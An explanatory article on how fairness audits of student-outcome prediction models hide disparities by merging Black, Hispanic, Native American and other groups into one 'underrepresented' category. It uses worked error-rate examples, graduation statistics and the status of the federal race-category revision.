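# How combining racial and ethnic groups hides disparities in predictive models of student outcomes

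## What do student-outcome models predict, and which groups do their audits compare?

A student-outcome model is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts a result for each student, such as a grade, re-enrolment, dropout or graduation. Colleges and schools use these predictions to decide whom to admit, which class a pupil should enter and which students an adviser should contact. Researchers check the models with fairness audits, which compare predictions and errors between groups, often racial or ethnic ones. In the United States, many audits merge several of these groups into one aggregate category and report a single figure for it. The category is most often "underrepresented minority" (URM), which usually means Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Because the figure is an average, it may not be accurate for any of the groups in the category.

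### From student records to a prediction

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, describe three steps in building and using such a system: measurement, model learning and action. Measurement means collecting records of past students whose results the institution already knows. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, used a fairly typical set of records, covering 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large US public university. They drew 58 features from each student's file. Some describe the student's background (gender, race, financial need and whether the parents went to college). Others describe the student's academic record before enrolment, such as high-school grades, admission test scores and transferred credits. The rest cover the degree programme and the first term, including the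 spread of letter grades.

Some models have less data to work with. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a replica of the model that a public college in Ontario uses. It relies on data the college has at intake, before students have any college grades, and its 46 features include first language and part of the postal code. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues added survey answers from secondary-school pupils and parents to past marks, which raised the accuracy of their maths predictions from 68% to 75%.

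Models also differ in what they count as success. Yu and colleagues predicted whether a student would return the following autumn. The Ontario college counts students as successful only if they complete their programme within the time allowed, so students who transfer elsewhere are counted as unsuccessful, as are those who fail. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002, and counted anyone who held a bachelor's degree eight years after their expected high school graduation as successful. This includes students who transferred before graduating, whom the Ontario college would count as unsuccessful.

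In the learning step, an algorithm searches the old records for the combination of features that best predicts the result. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Other methods combine many small decision trees. All of these methods find correlations in past students' records and use them to predict results for new students.

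The models output a probability, such as a 64% chance of graduating. To turn this into a yes-or-no prediction, the analyst sets a threshold and predicts success for students at or above it and failure for those below. Many software packages use 0.5 by default, which is a poor choice where few students drop out because hardly anyone may fall below it. Yu and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the share of predicted dropouts matched the share of students who dropped out in earlier years. Staffing can also affect the choice of threshold. The thresholds in the Ontario study flagged roughly 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, about as many as advisers there could contact.

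Institutions differ most in how they act on predictions. In an early-warning system, a low prediction puts the student's name on an adviser's list. Gándara and colleagues also mention uses in admissions and budgeting, and cite a 2018 survey of nearly 1,000 institutions in which 89% had invested something in predictive analytics. Institutions that have invested may not use it routinely, though. In a poll by the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE (2024), the most common use of predictive analytics was to inform decisions about enrolment, and only 33% of respondents reported it.

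### Counting the errors

Take an invented class of 100 students, of whom 60 graduate and 40 do not. A model made a prediction for each of them beforehand. "Positive" here always means a prediction of success, and "negative" a prediction of failure. A confusion matrix sorts the students by what the model predicted and what then happened:

| | Predicted to succeed | Predicted to fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
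| Graduated | 54 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Did not graduate | 8 (false positives) | 32 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The model was right about 54 + 32 = 86 students, so its accuracy is 86%. Accuracy combines two kinds of error that auditors measure separately. The false negative rate is the share of graduates for whom the model predicted failure: 6 out of 60, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of non-graduates for whom it predicted success: 8 out of 40, or 20%. The model predicted success for 62 of the 100 students. If the college raises the threshold, the model predicts success for fewer students, so the false positive rate falls or stays level while the false negative rate rises or stays level.

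Now suppose that the class consists of two groups of 50:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated | 40 | 20 |
| False negatives | 2 | 4 |
| False positives | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Share predicted to succeed | 86% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 10% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the difference in its errors. Among students who will graduate, the model is four times as likely to predict failure for those in group B as for those in group A. Among students who will not graduate, it is five times as likely to predict success for those in group A as for those in group B.

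Each common fairness measure requires one or two of these quantities to be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires the same share of each group to be predicted to succeed, and in the invented class the shares are 86% and 38%. Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, and equalized odds requires both. Gándara and colleagues measure how far a model departs from equalized odds by averaging the gaps in the false positive rate and the true positive rate (100% minus the false negative rate). In the invented class, these gaps are 40 and 15 points, so the average is 27.5 points.

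Calibration concerns the predicted probabilities, before any threshold is applied. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the students it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed, and likewise for every other probability. Auditors can test this separately in each group, but they need the predicted probabilities, which the confusion matrix doesn't contain.

When groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy calibration, equalized odds and statistical parity together, a mathematical result that McConvey and colleagues take as the starting point of their study. In the example, a perfect model would predict success for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, because those are the true rates. It would make no errors but would still violate statistical parity. Real models do make errors, and Jeong and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated classifier must then have unequal error rates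 if the groups' success rates differ. Auditors therefore have to state which measure they used, because a model that fails one measure may not have failed the one that matters.

Metric names can mislead anyone comparing studies, because their meaning depends on which outcome counts as positive. Yu and colleagues treat dropout as the positive result, a natural choice for a warning system, so their "recall" is the share of actual dropouts that the model identifies. If success were the positive result, that share would be 100% minus the false positive rate, and a gap that they list under equal opportunity would be a gap in predictive equality.

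### What an error costs the student

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the institution uses it. In an early-warning system, the institution offers help to students who are predicted to fail. A false negative is a student who is predicted to fail but would have succeeded anyway. This student takes up one of the adviser's appointments and may feel stigmatised by the call. A false positive is a struggling student who isn't offered help because the model predicts success. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case of an international student in his first semester who is studying in his third language. The model scores him as likely to succeed because earlier international students completed their programmes at high rates, and his adviser first learns of him when he fails to register for the next term. McConvey and colleagues consider false positives the more insidious error,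 which is reasonable if the help works, but they also note limited evidence that such interventions reduce dropout.

When the prediction decides admission, a false negative is the more serious error for the applicant, because someone who would have graduated is turned away. A false positive gives the applicant a place and a chance to graduate, at the risk of leaving without a degree. Placement in school maths is similar. Jeong and colleagues imagine a school that puts ninth-graders in an advanced class if the model places them in the top half, and in a basic class otherwise. A false positive gives the pupil the "benefit of the doubt", while a false negative sends a capable pupil to the basic class. Since each maths course builds on the one before, that pupil may never reach the later courses.

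The same gap between groups can therefore help or hurt students. The models that Gándara and colleagues tested too often predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate. Gándara and colleagues observe that such a model could keep these students out if a college used it for admission, but could direct extra resources to them if the college used it for support. Even the extra support can hurt students if staff come to see them as less able. Kizilcec and Lee mention the Pygmalion effect, in which teachers expect less of a student and the student's performance falls as a result.

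### Which students count as underrepresented

Most American audits start from the federal government's racial and ethnic categories. Colleges must ask students a two-part question, according to *Collecting Race And Ethnicity Data from Students and Staff*, guidance from the National Center for Education Statistics. The first part asks whether the student is Hispanic or Latino, and the second asks the student to select one or more of five races: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Students may decline to answer. The college then reports the answers to the federal government in nine categories. Anyone who answers yes to the first part counts as Hispanic, whatever their race. Non-Hispanic students who select more than one race are counted under "two or more races". Students who are not US residents have their own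 category regardless of race, and another category is for students whose race and ethnicity are unknown. The scheme implements standards that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 1997. The office has since revised them but keeps postponing the deadlines for implementing the revision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

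"Underrepresented" is not one of the nine. Researchers assemble that category themselves, and they do not assemble it in the same way. Yu and colleagues define URM as "not Asian or White". Gándara and colleagues, who also report results for each group separately, form an "unprivileged" category of Black and Hispanic students and those of two or more races. Jeong and colleagues combine Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils. All three set the merged category against White and Asian students, so the designs look alike until one follows the smaller groups through them:

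| Students | Yu and colleagues | Gándara and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Merged category | Merged category | Merged category |
| Hispanic | Merged category | Merged category | Merged category |
| Native American | Merged category | Not listed | Merged category |
| Two or more races | Merged category | Merged category | Not stated |
| Pacific Islander | Merged category | Comparison group | Not stated |
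| Asian | Comparison group | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| White | Comparison group | Comparison group | Comparison group |

(The first column of results takes the words "not Asian or White" literally.)

Only Black and Hispanic students belong to the merged category in all three audits. Pacific Islander students are underrepresented by Yu and colleagues' definition because they are neither Asian nor White, but Gándara and colleagues group them with Asian and Hawaiian students in a single category that they treat as privileged. Gándara and colleagues' breakdown of the data has no separate row for Native American students.

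Students who select more than one race are harder to classify. If a non-Hispanic student selects both American Indian and White on a college form, the federal report counts that student under two or more races, which Yu and colleagues and Gándara and colleagues include in their merged categories. Jeong and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether to count the same student as Native American or leave the student out, so an analyst applying their grouping to the college's records would have to choose.

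The audits also use different criteria to group students. Jeong and colleagues combine White and Asian pupils because both are well represented in science and engineering education. Gándara and colleagues combine them because both have high rates of educational attainment, though they concede that "Asian" covers a diverse set of students. A group could meet one criterion and not the other, so if two audits report different false negative rates for underrepresented students, part of the difference may come from which groups each audit counts as underrepresented rather than from the models or the colleges.

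## How different are the outcomes and circumstances of the students who are grouped together?

Black, Hispanic, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial students all count as underrepresented in at least one audit. But these groups stay in college and graduate at quite different rates, and the differences exist before any model makes a prediction.

### Rates of staying and finishing

The National Student Clearinghouse's *Black and Hispanic College Freshmen Return for Their Second Year* (2026) defines persistence as the share of new students who are in any college a year later, and retention as the share who are still at the college where they started. Of the 2.62 million students who entered in autumn 2024, 77.1% persisted, and 69.1% were still at the same college.

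The table below gives each group's persistence rate, as Higher Ed Dive reported it, and two measures of completion. The first, from JBHE's *An Update on the Racial Gap in Six-Year College Completion Rates* (2025), uses Clearinghouse data. It covers full-time and part-time students at two-year and four-year colleges, and counts any certificate or degree they earned within six years, even at another college. The second, from NCES, covers only full-time students who began a bachelor's degree at a four-year college, and counts only those who earned it there within six years.

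| | In any college a year later (2024 starters) | Any certificate or degree within six years (2019 starters) | Bachelor's degree from first college within six years (2016 full-time starters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 65.7% | 45.2% | 43.3% |
| Pacific Islander | 66.8% | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| Black | 70.0% | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Hispanic | 74.5% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Two or more races | 78.9% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
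| White | 82.1% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Asian | 90.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |

A rate for the first five groups combined would depend on how many students each group contributes. Suppose that a combined category of 100 students contains 60 Hispanic, 30 Black and 8 multiracial students, plus one Native American and one Pacific Islander student. With the rates above, the category compares with White and Asian students as follows:

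| | In any college a year later | Any certificate or degree | Bachelor's degree from first college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for the combined category | 73.3% | 49.2% | 55.1% |
| Gap to White students | 8.8 points | 19.8 points | 12.8 points |
| Gap to Asian students | 16.7 points | 26.5 points | 22.9 points |
| Highest minus lowest group inside the category | 13.2 points | 15.5 points | 17.1 points |

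On two of the three measures, the range among groups inside the category is larger than the gap between the category and White students. This comparison is a little unfair because the range depends only on the two most extreme groups, one of which may be tiny. Under Jeong and colleagues' definition, which includes only Black, Hispanic and Native American students, the ranges fall to 8.8, 6.5 and 16.0 points.

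The two largest groups are enough to show the problem. On the bachelor's measure, Hispanic students are 8.6 points below White students and 13.4 points above Black students, so they are closer to the comparison group than to the other main group in their own category. When the count includes every kind of student and credential, Hispanic students are closer to Black students, at 6.5 points above them and 18.5 points below White students.

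Transfers account for some of the difference between measures. In the Clearinghouse data, 70.0% of Black students were enrolled at any college after a year, but 59.6% were still at their first one, so about 10 in 100 had transferred. Among Hispanic students, whose retention rate was 66.9%, fewer than 8 in 100 had transferred. A model that predicts retention counts all of these students as failures. The bachelor's measure has the same limitation. NCES lists 18.6% of Black students and 12.9% of Hispanic students as having transferred out, and if all of them had graduated elsewhere, the gap would shrink from 13.4 points to 7.7. These transfer figures are incomplete because only colleges with a substantial role in preparing students for transfer have to report them.

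The groups' bachelor's rates are also rising at different speeds. Between the students who started in 2011 and those who started in 2016, the rate rose by 6.1 percentage points for Black students, 3.5 for White students and 2.8 for Pacific Islander students. Black students therefore gained on White students, while Pacific Islander students fell slightly further behind. With the invented mix above, the combined category would have gained a little over a point on White students.

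### Differences inside a single category

Each row of the first table is itself an average. On the bachelor's measure, 50.9% of Black women graduated, compared with 39.2% of Black men, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Black and Hispanic students overall.

The federal categories do not separate students by national origin. Every Learner Everywhere, a network that promotes digital learning in colleges, compiled figures that do from government data and surveys in *Toward Ending the Monolithic View of "Underrepresented Students"* (2022). Among Asian Americans aged 18 to 24, 78% of those of Chinese origin were in college in 2016, compared with 23% of those of Burmese origin. About a quarter of Southeast Asian adults had not finished high school, twice the share among Asian adults as a whole.

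Splitting the Asian category into East, South and Southeast Asian would reveal some disparities but still hide others. Among South Asians, the child poverty rate was 6% for Indian children and 37% for Bangladeshi children. Filipino children, who would be counted as Southeast Asian, had the same 6% rate as Indian children.

Hispanic young people differ almost as widely. In 2016, college enrolment among 18- to 24-year-olds ranged from 27% for those of Honduran origin to 64% for those of Chilean origin. Among adults aged 25 and over, 9% of Salvadorans and Guatemalans held at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 55% of Venezuelans.

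About 10% of the Black population was born abroad, and another 9% has at least one immigrant parent. Among Black immigrants over 25, 11% of those from Somalia and 64% of those from Nigeria had a bachelor's degree. These figures compare immigrants from different countries, so a college can't use them to determine whether students from Black immigrant families do better or worse than students whose families have been in the United States for generations.

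These figures by origin describe young people or adults in the general population, while a student-outcome model covers only enrolled students. Some of the Nigerian graduates will have earned their degrees before emigrating. A college could find smaller differences among its own students, because those who enrol from groups with low enrolment may be mainly the best prepared.

Colleges differ in whom they count as Native American. Tribal colleges, which tribes charter and run, count only students who are enrolled members of a federally recognised tribe or have a biological parent who is. Other colleges rely on how students identify themselves. Erica Moore of the American Indian Higher Education Consortium told Every Learner Everywhere that a student who is both Black and Lakota isn't counted as Indigenous. Colleges usually put such a student in "two or more races", a category that researchers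 have seldom examined, according to Wong-Campbell, Gerhardson and colleagues (2024), in *Disrupting Quantitative Monoracism in Institutional Research*. The category's completion rate of about 60% combines students with very different backgrounds, so it may be a poor guide to a Black and Lakota student's chances of completing.

### Why the same help may not suit everyone

Two groups can have similar completion rates for different reasons, including financial ones. According to research quoted by Every Learner Everywhere, Native American and Black students were more likely than others to borrow for college and to have trouble repaying. Hispanic students were more likely to receive grants without borrowing, and less likely than Black students to have unmanageable debts. Among White students, those with richer parents owed less, but this was not true among Black students.

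Suppose a college offers a loan to every underrepresented student its early-warning system flags, so that the student can give up a job and study full-time. The loan might suit a Hispanic student who plans to work in a nearby city after graduating, but it could be a bad offer for a Native American student who plans to go home to a reservation. Moore explained that tribal colleges avoid student loans because jobs are scarce in tribal communities and graduates who return there are more likely to default. The two students might have the same predicted chance of graduating, and the college would offer them the same loan. A grant would avoid the risk of default but would cost the college more.

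Distance and community ties matter too. Moore pointed out that many tribal communities are far from any college. A literature review that Every Learner Everywhere cites found that Native American students rated social support the most important factor in staying enrolled, and that many persisted to improve life for their families and communities. A student who has moved hundreds of miles to a large university may need regular contact with home more than tutoring.

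English tutoring could also easily go to the wrong students. Colleges tend to confuse students who grew up speaking Spanish at home with students who are still learning English, although the first group is proficient in English and speaks mainly English outside the home. If a college offered English classes to all its underrepresented students, a Black student who had recently arrived as a refugee might benefit a great deal, while a Hispanic student born in Texas would gain nothing. If the college offered the classes only to Hispanic students, it would exclude the refugee.

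Immigration status also affects students' finances, since those without legal status cannot receive federal student aid. Black immigrants are more likely than other immigrants to have become citizens or entered as refugees or asylum seekers, and less likely to be in the country without authorisation. Two students from immigrant families in the same combined category may therefore qualify for quite different financial aid.

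Differences in preparation are harder to measure. *Education Pays* (Grogan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a College Board survey of about 30,000 high-school seniors. Among those planning to attend a four-year college, 37% of both Black and Hispanic students felt very prepared, compared with 48% of White students. Black students were less likely than Hispanic students to credit advanced high-school courses (60% compared with 69%) and more likely to credit their own research into college (61% compared with 53%). But these answers measure confidence rather than preparation itself. Asian students were the least likely to feel very prepared (34%), even though Asian students have the highest completion rate of any group. The survey also over-represents students with high grades and those with graduate parents.

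Background characteristics may also predict outcomes differently in different groups. In most groups, twelfth-graders from better-off families score higher in maths. But more than half of Black twelfth-graders scored below the basic level, whether or not their family income was low enough to qualify for the national school lunch programme. Having a parent with some college experience made more difference to Black pupils' scores than to those of other groups. If college results follow the same pattern, family income will improve a model's predictions less for Black students than for others.

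The groups also differ in the types of college they attend. Grogan and colleagues found that among students in the high-school class of 2024 who took the SAT or PSAT, 20% of Hispanic students entered a public two-year college within a year, compared with 12% to 14% of students in other groups. Black, Native American and Hispanic students are more likely than White and Asian students to attend for-profit colleges, where debts tend to be larger.

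### The argument against a uniform group

Every Learner Everywhere argues that colleges which see only combined figures will design support for a typical underrepresented student who does not exist. They may also overlook small groups entirely. At mostly White universities, for example, an asterisk often replaces the figure for Native American students because there are too few of them. The organisation also objects that combined figures encourage staff to ask what the students lack, when the college's own timetable or aid rules may be the obstacle. It accepts that colleges sometimes need combined data to start a discussion. But it doesn't think finer categories are enough by themselves, and it recommends that colleges also ask individual students what is holding them back.

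There is good evidence, from official statistics and large surveys, that the groups differ in degrees, enrolment, poverty and debt. There is much less evidence that they face different obstacles once they are in class. Every Learner Everywhere tried to document those obstacles, especially in digital learning, but acknowledges that it could not find enough data to make a conclusive case. It cites a review of hundreds of publications on educational technology, of which only 17 included the Black, Hispanic and Indigenous students of interest.

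For the rest, Every Learner Everywhere relies on interviews with 17 people, seven of them students. Its account of student loans is testimony from Moore, who works with many tribal colleges. Kristal Moore Clemons, who has helped to launch online degrees at two historically Black colleges, said in her interview that Black families do not want their children to take on student debt. That seems at odds with the high borrowing rates among Black students, although families may borrow because they have no other way to pay. The interviewees were also confident that tailored support would help, but the interviews cannot measure its effect. Every Learner Everywhere mentions some programmes with results, such as the American Indian Student Center at South Dakota State University. Moore said that Native enrolment and graduations there have been growing, but without a comparison group it is unclear how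 much of the growth is due to the centre.

Some of the interviews support the opposite view. Renee Restivo Rivera, a multiracial single mother who works as a bar manager, said that low income and clashes between work and classes held her back more than her ethnicity. She had to miss study sessions where the instructor gave information about the final exam, because she had arranged her shifts before she knew about them. A White student with the same job would have missed them too. Sarah Whitley, who directs a national centre for first-generation students, warned that programmes for small groups need full-time staff and cannot reach everyone who needs help.

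### How much do income and college type explain?

National data support Restivo Rivera's view that money and time matter a great deal. In the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Yearly Progress and Completion* (2025), 67.1% of students who started full-time finished within six years, against 34.1% of those who started part-time. This 33-point gap is more than twice the range among the five groups on the same measure. Students from richer neighbourhoods also had much higher completion rates than those from poorer ones. Part-time study may be one reason why some groups finish late. *Most College Graduates Finish Degrees On Time, but Data Reveals Disparities* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that Black, Hispanic and Native American graduates often took more than four years, as did part-time and transfer students of any background.

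The gaps between colleges are even larger. NCES reports a bachelor's graduation rate of 26.6% at public four-year colleges that admit all applicants, and 91.4% at those that accept fewer than a quarter. Selective colleges choose students who were likely to graduate anyway, so the gap doesn't measure how well the colleges teach. But two groups could have very different national rates simply because they attend different colleges.

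The American Council on Education's *Six-Year Completion Rates* covers students tracked to spring 2017. Of those who started at the most research-intensive universities, 86.6% finished, compared with 41.1% at associate colleges, which mainly award two-year degrees. But Black students had the lowest completion rate in every sector of higher education, so the type of college cannot explain the whole gap between them and other students.

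Part-time and two-year enrollment seems to explain more of the completion gap with White students for Hispanic students than for Black or Native American students. Among all students, Hispanic students finish at a rate 18.5 points below that of White students, but the gap is 8.6 points on the bachelor's measure, which leaves out part-time students and two-year colleges. For Black students the gap is 25.0 points on the broad measure and 22.0 on the narrow one, and for Native American students it is 23.8 and 24.6. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different years and treat transfers differently. But if every recorded transfer student had graduated elsewhere, Black students would still be 15.6 points behind White students, and Hispanic students 7.9. A policy that moved more students into full-time study at four-year colleges might therefore do much more for Hispanic students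 than for Black or Native American students. To test this, researchers would need to compare students with the same income, preparation and type of college, which none of these tables does.

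## Why are groups combined, and when is that justified?

Researchers and colleges have several reasons for combining groups whose results differ widely. Some groups have few students, privacy rules restrict publishing small counts, and some software accepts only two groups. Later studies often copy the categories of earlier ones, and official forms have their own categories. Some people also think the groups belong together because they share a history of exclusion.

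Whether a reason for combining groups is good depends on what the college is doing with the data. It can record each student's full answer, analyse the groups separately and still publish only a combined figure.

| Reason for combining groups | Does it apply to collecting data? | To analysing it? | To publishing results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few students in a group | No | Only to the small groups, and at a cost | Only to the small groups |
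| Privacy rules | No | Only for outsiders who cannot see full records | Yes, for small groups |
| Two-group software | No | Only to the step that uses the software | No |
| Comparison with earlier studies | No | Yes, as an extra result | Yes, as an extra result |
| Official formats | No, they set a minimum | No | Yes, in the official report |
| Shared history of exclusion | No | Only for questions about the whole category | Only for questions about the whole category |

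None of these reasons for combining groups justifies collecting less detail. A college can combine groups later, but it cannot separate students whose detailed answers it never recorded. More detailed questions do make the form longer, and some students would rather not answer them.

### How often researchers explain their categories

Most researchers don't say why they chose their racial categories. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) covers 60 papers dealing with race that were presented between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Only 13 gave any reason for their categories. Of the 24 papers that named specific categories, nine gave a reason.

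Those 24 papers used 14 different schemes. Eleven papers compared only Black and White people, three compared White with non-White people, and two compared Black with non-Black people. Eight papers had more than two racial groups, but rarely the same ones. None of the 24 used the exact categories of the US census. Only three disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, another counted them as "other", and the third left them out.

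Four papers reported results under more than one scheme, and only one of these explained why. It combined groups with few observations to make its statistics more robust. Abdu and colleagues warn that researchers could hide discrimination by picking whichever scheme makes the groups look equal, but they don't accuse anyone of doing so. Their sample covers the early years of one conference. They also read only what the papers stated, so some researchers may have had good reasons that they left out for lack of space.

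Education research has a similar gap. In *Racial Category Usage in Education Research*, Baker, Ford and colleagues (2022) examined the original empirical studies that the American Educational Research Association published in its non-review journals from 2009 to 2019. Two-thirds used at least one term for a racial category, and the share rose from about half to almost three-quarters over the period. Few studies used terms for Indigenous people, multiracial people or students whose race was unknown. A count of terms can't show whether the other studies merged these students into a larger category, excluded them or had none in the sample, but in each case readers can't learn how Native American students fared.

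### Too few students

The best reason for combining groups is that some are too small to give reliable error rates. Suppose a college has 912 underrepresented students, of whom 600 are Hispanic, 300 are Black and 12 are Native American. Ten of the Native American students graduate. If the college's model wrongly predicted failure for two of those ten, their false negative rate is 20%. One more error would raise it to 30%, but one student's result isn't enough reason to redesign a model.

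Combining the groups gives a steadier figure, but the model's errors for Native American students barely affect it. Suppose 490 of the Black and Hispanic students also graduate, and the model wrongly predicted failure for 49 of them. If it made no errors among the ten Native American graduates, the false negative rate for the combined category would be 9.8%. If it was wrong about all ten, the rate would be 11.8%. An auditor who saw only the combined rate could not tell whether the model was right or wrong about the Native American graduates.

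The auditor would do better to report the small group's result with its uncertainty, or to pool data from several years of students. Colleges often merge all three groups because one is small, even though the other two are large enough to report separately.

A model may need to be trained on the records of all 912 students, and of White and Asian students too, to find reliable patterns. The auditor can still count its errors separately for each group.

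Public schools face the same problem every year, because federal law holds them responsible for the results of particular groups of pupils. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, each state sets a minimum group size, and a school is not held responsible for a group smaller than that. The minimum must be statistically sound, the same for every group, and large enough to protect pupils' identities. Most states have chosen a number between 10 and 30. If the minimum is 20, a school with 12 Black, 11 Hispanic and 9 Native American pupils is not held responsible for any of these groups, although together they include 32 pupils.

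Some states dealt with this by creating "super subgroups", large categories that could include low-income pupils, English learners and pupils with disabilities as well as racial minorities. From 2012, the Education Department waived parts of the previous law, the No Child Left Behind Act, for more than 40 states, and many of them used the waivers to judge schools on one such category. In the small school above, a super subgroup would include 32 pupils whom the state would otherwise have ignored.

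Combining groups could do harm in a large school. Suppose a school has 200 Black and 200 Hispanic pupils, and half of each group passes the state maths test. If the pass rate then rises to 60% among Hispanic pupils and falls to 44% among Black pupils, the combined rate rises from 50% to 52%. The state would record an improvement and miss the decline among Black pupils, even though each group was large enough to measure separately.

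The 2015 law does not mention super subgroups, but it limits their use. States must set separate goals for low-income pupils, pupils from each major racial and ethnic group, pupils with disabilities and English learners, and must judge schools on each group's results. A state can add a super subgroup to cover pupils in small schools, but can't use it to replace the separate groups. Each state decides which racial groups are "major". The law applies only to public schools, so a college that audits a model has no such rule to follow.

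### Privacy

Federal privacy law generally requires schools and colleges to get consent before disclosing information that identifies a student. A percentage can be enough to identify someone. If a degree programme has two Native American students and the college publishes a dropout rate of 50% for them, each can work out what happened to the other. A rate of 0% or 100% reveals everyone's result, however large the group.

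Colleges therefore suppress small counts or merge them into larger ones, but merging doesn't always protect students' privacy. For example, a college might report that 60 of its 100 underrepresented students graduated, including 22 of 40 Black students and 37 of 58 Hispanic students. Anyone could then subtract and find that one of the two remaining students graduated. To protect those two students, the college would also have to withhold another figure, perhaps the one for Black students, even though a group of 40 is large enough to publish on its own.

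Privacy is a strong reason to restrict what a college publishes but a poor one to restrict what it examines, since staff who need the records for their work may use them. In the federal government's survey of schools, for example, schools report data on pupils by race and ethnicity, and the public receives the results "in a privacy protected format", according to the U.S. Department of Education's *2023-24 CRDC School Form* (2025).

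An outside researcher who has only the public file may have to use the categories it contains. But the college could run the researcher's audit on its own computers, look at every group, and release only results that don't identify anyone. The published report should list the groups the college checked and those it left out, so that readers don't mistake a missing figure for a good result.

### Software that accepts two groups

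Some fairness software compares one "privileged" group with one "unprivileged" group and cannot handle a third. Abdu and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which Friedler and colleagues prepared special versions of their data for such algorithms, coding the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. If White students are the privileged group, this coding puts Asian students, who have the highest completion rates in the country, in the same category as Black and Native American students.

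Researchers also sometimes limit the groups they use to save computing time. Kearns and colleagues (2019) wanted to check a very large number of possible groups, so they used only two racial attributes, the percentages of White and Black people in a community, to keep the calculation manageable. Abdu and colleagues suspect that technical convenience explains many of the two-group comparisons they found, though few of the papers give this reason.

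This reason is weak for an ordinary audit. An auditor who wants false negative rates for seven racial groups needs seven tables like those in the first section, which a spreadsheet can produce. An auditor who prefers a program that takes only two groups can run it once for each other group, using White students as the comparison.

Software that changes a model to reduce bias is harder to replace, and an analyst may have to give it a combined category. The analyst can still separate the groups afterward to check the result, as Gándara and colleagues did.

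### Comparison with earlier studies

A researcher who wants to know whether models have become fairer since 2021 needs to measure what researchers measured then. If those researchers reported only a combined category, the new study must report one too.

"Underrepresented minority" has no fixed membership, so two studies can use the label for different groups of people. Terminology also varies in other fields. Baker and colleagues cite a review of four major medical journals in which researchers had used 116 different terms for racial categories.

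Publishing separate results for each group solves most of the comparability problem, because later researchers can combine them as they need. Suppose an audit reports that its model wrongly predicted failure for 12 of 80 Black graduates and 18 of 200 Hispanic graduates. A researcher can add the counts to get 30 of 280, or 10.7%, for the two groups together, or calculate a different combination. A researcher who has only the 10.7% can't recover the 15% for Black students or the 9% for Hispanic students. Comparability therefore justifies publishing a combined figure alongside the separate ones and the number of students in each group, but not publishing it alone.

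Sometimes groups have to be combined because older data did not separate them. The federal government's 1977 categories included a single "Asian or Pacific Islander" group, which the government split in two in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). Anyone who compares graduation rates from 1990 with those of today has to recombine the two groups.

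### Official categories, and the revision that stalled

The government requires colleges to report students in nine categories. Colleges often cite this requirement to explain the categories they use, but it doesn't explain why they merge several of the nine into "underrepresented". No federal form that colleges fill in using these nine categories asks them to do that. Colleges may also record more detail than they report. For example, a college can ask whether an Asian student is Hmong or Chinese, keep the answer, and report the student to the government as Asian.

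The federal categories were due to become more detailed under a new standard for federal data, the *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Education, one question replaces the separate questions about Hispanic ethnicity and race, and people can choose as many answers as they like. "Middle Eastern or North African" becomes a separate category, which makes seven in all. Agencies must also collect more detail than these seven categories unless they obtain an exemption.

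Estimates of how many people the new category would affect range from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on whether the count relies on ancestry, race or other characteristics (Meguerditchian, 2026, *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*). The 1997 standard counts these people as White, so most audits place them in the comparison group. If colleges adopted the new categories, Yu and colleagues' definition of underrepresented, "not Asian or White", read literally, would move many of them into the combined category. That category's false negative rate could then change from one year to the next even if the model and the students stayed the same.

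For now, that is unlikely to happen. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the new standard was still in effect but gave agencies more time to comply. They now have until 28 September 2029 to change their forms (Michigan Public, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026). They must first submit plans for the change, which were originally due by September 2025 and are now due by 28 March 2027 (Office of Management and Budget, 2026).

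The government may abandon the revision. In December 2025, NPR (2025) reported that Mark Calabria, the chief statistician, had said it was "premature to say where we'll end up". His comment was the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. In May 2026, the Census Bureau announced that its largest annual survey, the American Community Survey, would use the 1997 standard, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. As recently as April, the bureau had confirmed that the survey would use the new categories.

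On 10 September 2026, the Census Bureau went further and proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. That census would be the first since 1790 without racial data, according to the Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026). The bureau's stated reason in the draft rule was to avoid distortions from "personal questions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The rule was still only a proposal in December.

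A college could still audit its model without census data, because the audit would use the college's own student records. But the college would find it harder to learn whether its students resemble the local population, or how many young people in the area belong to a small group.

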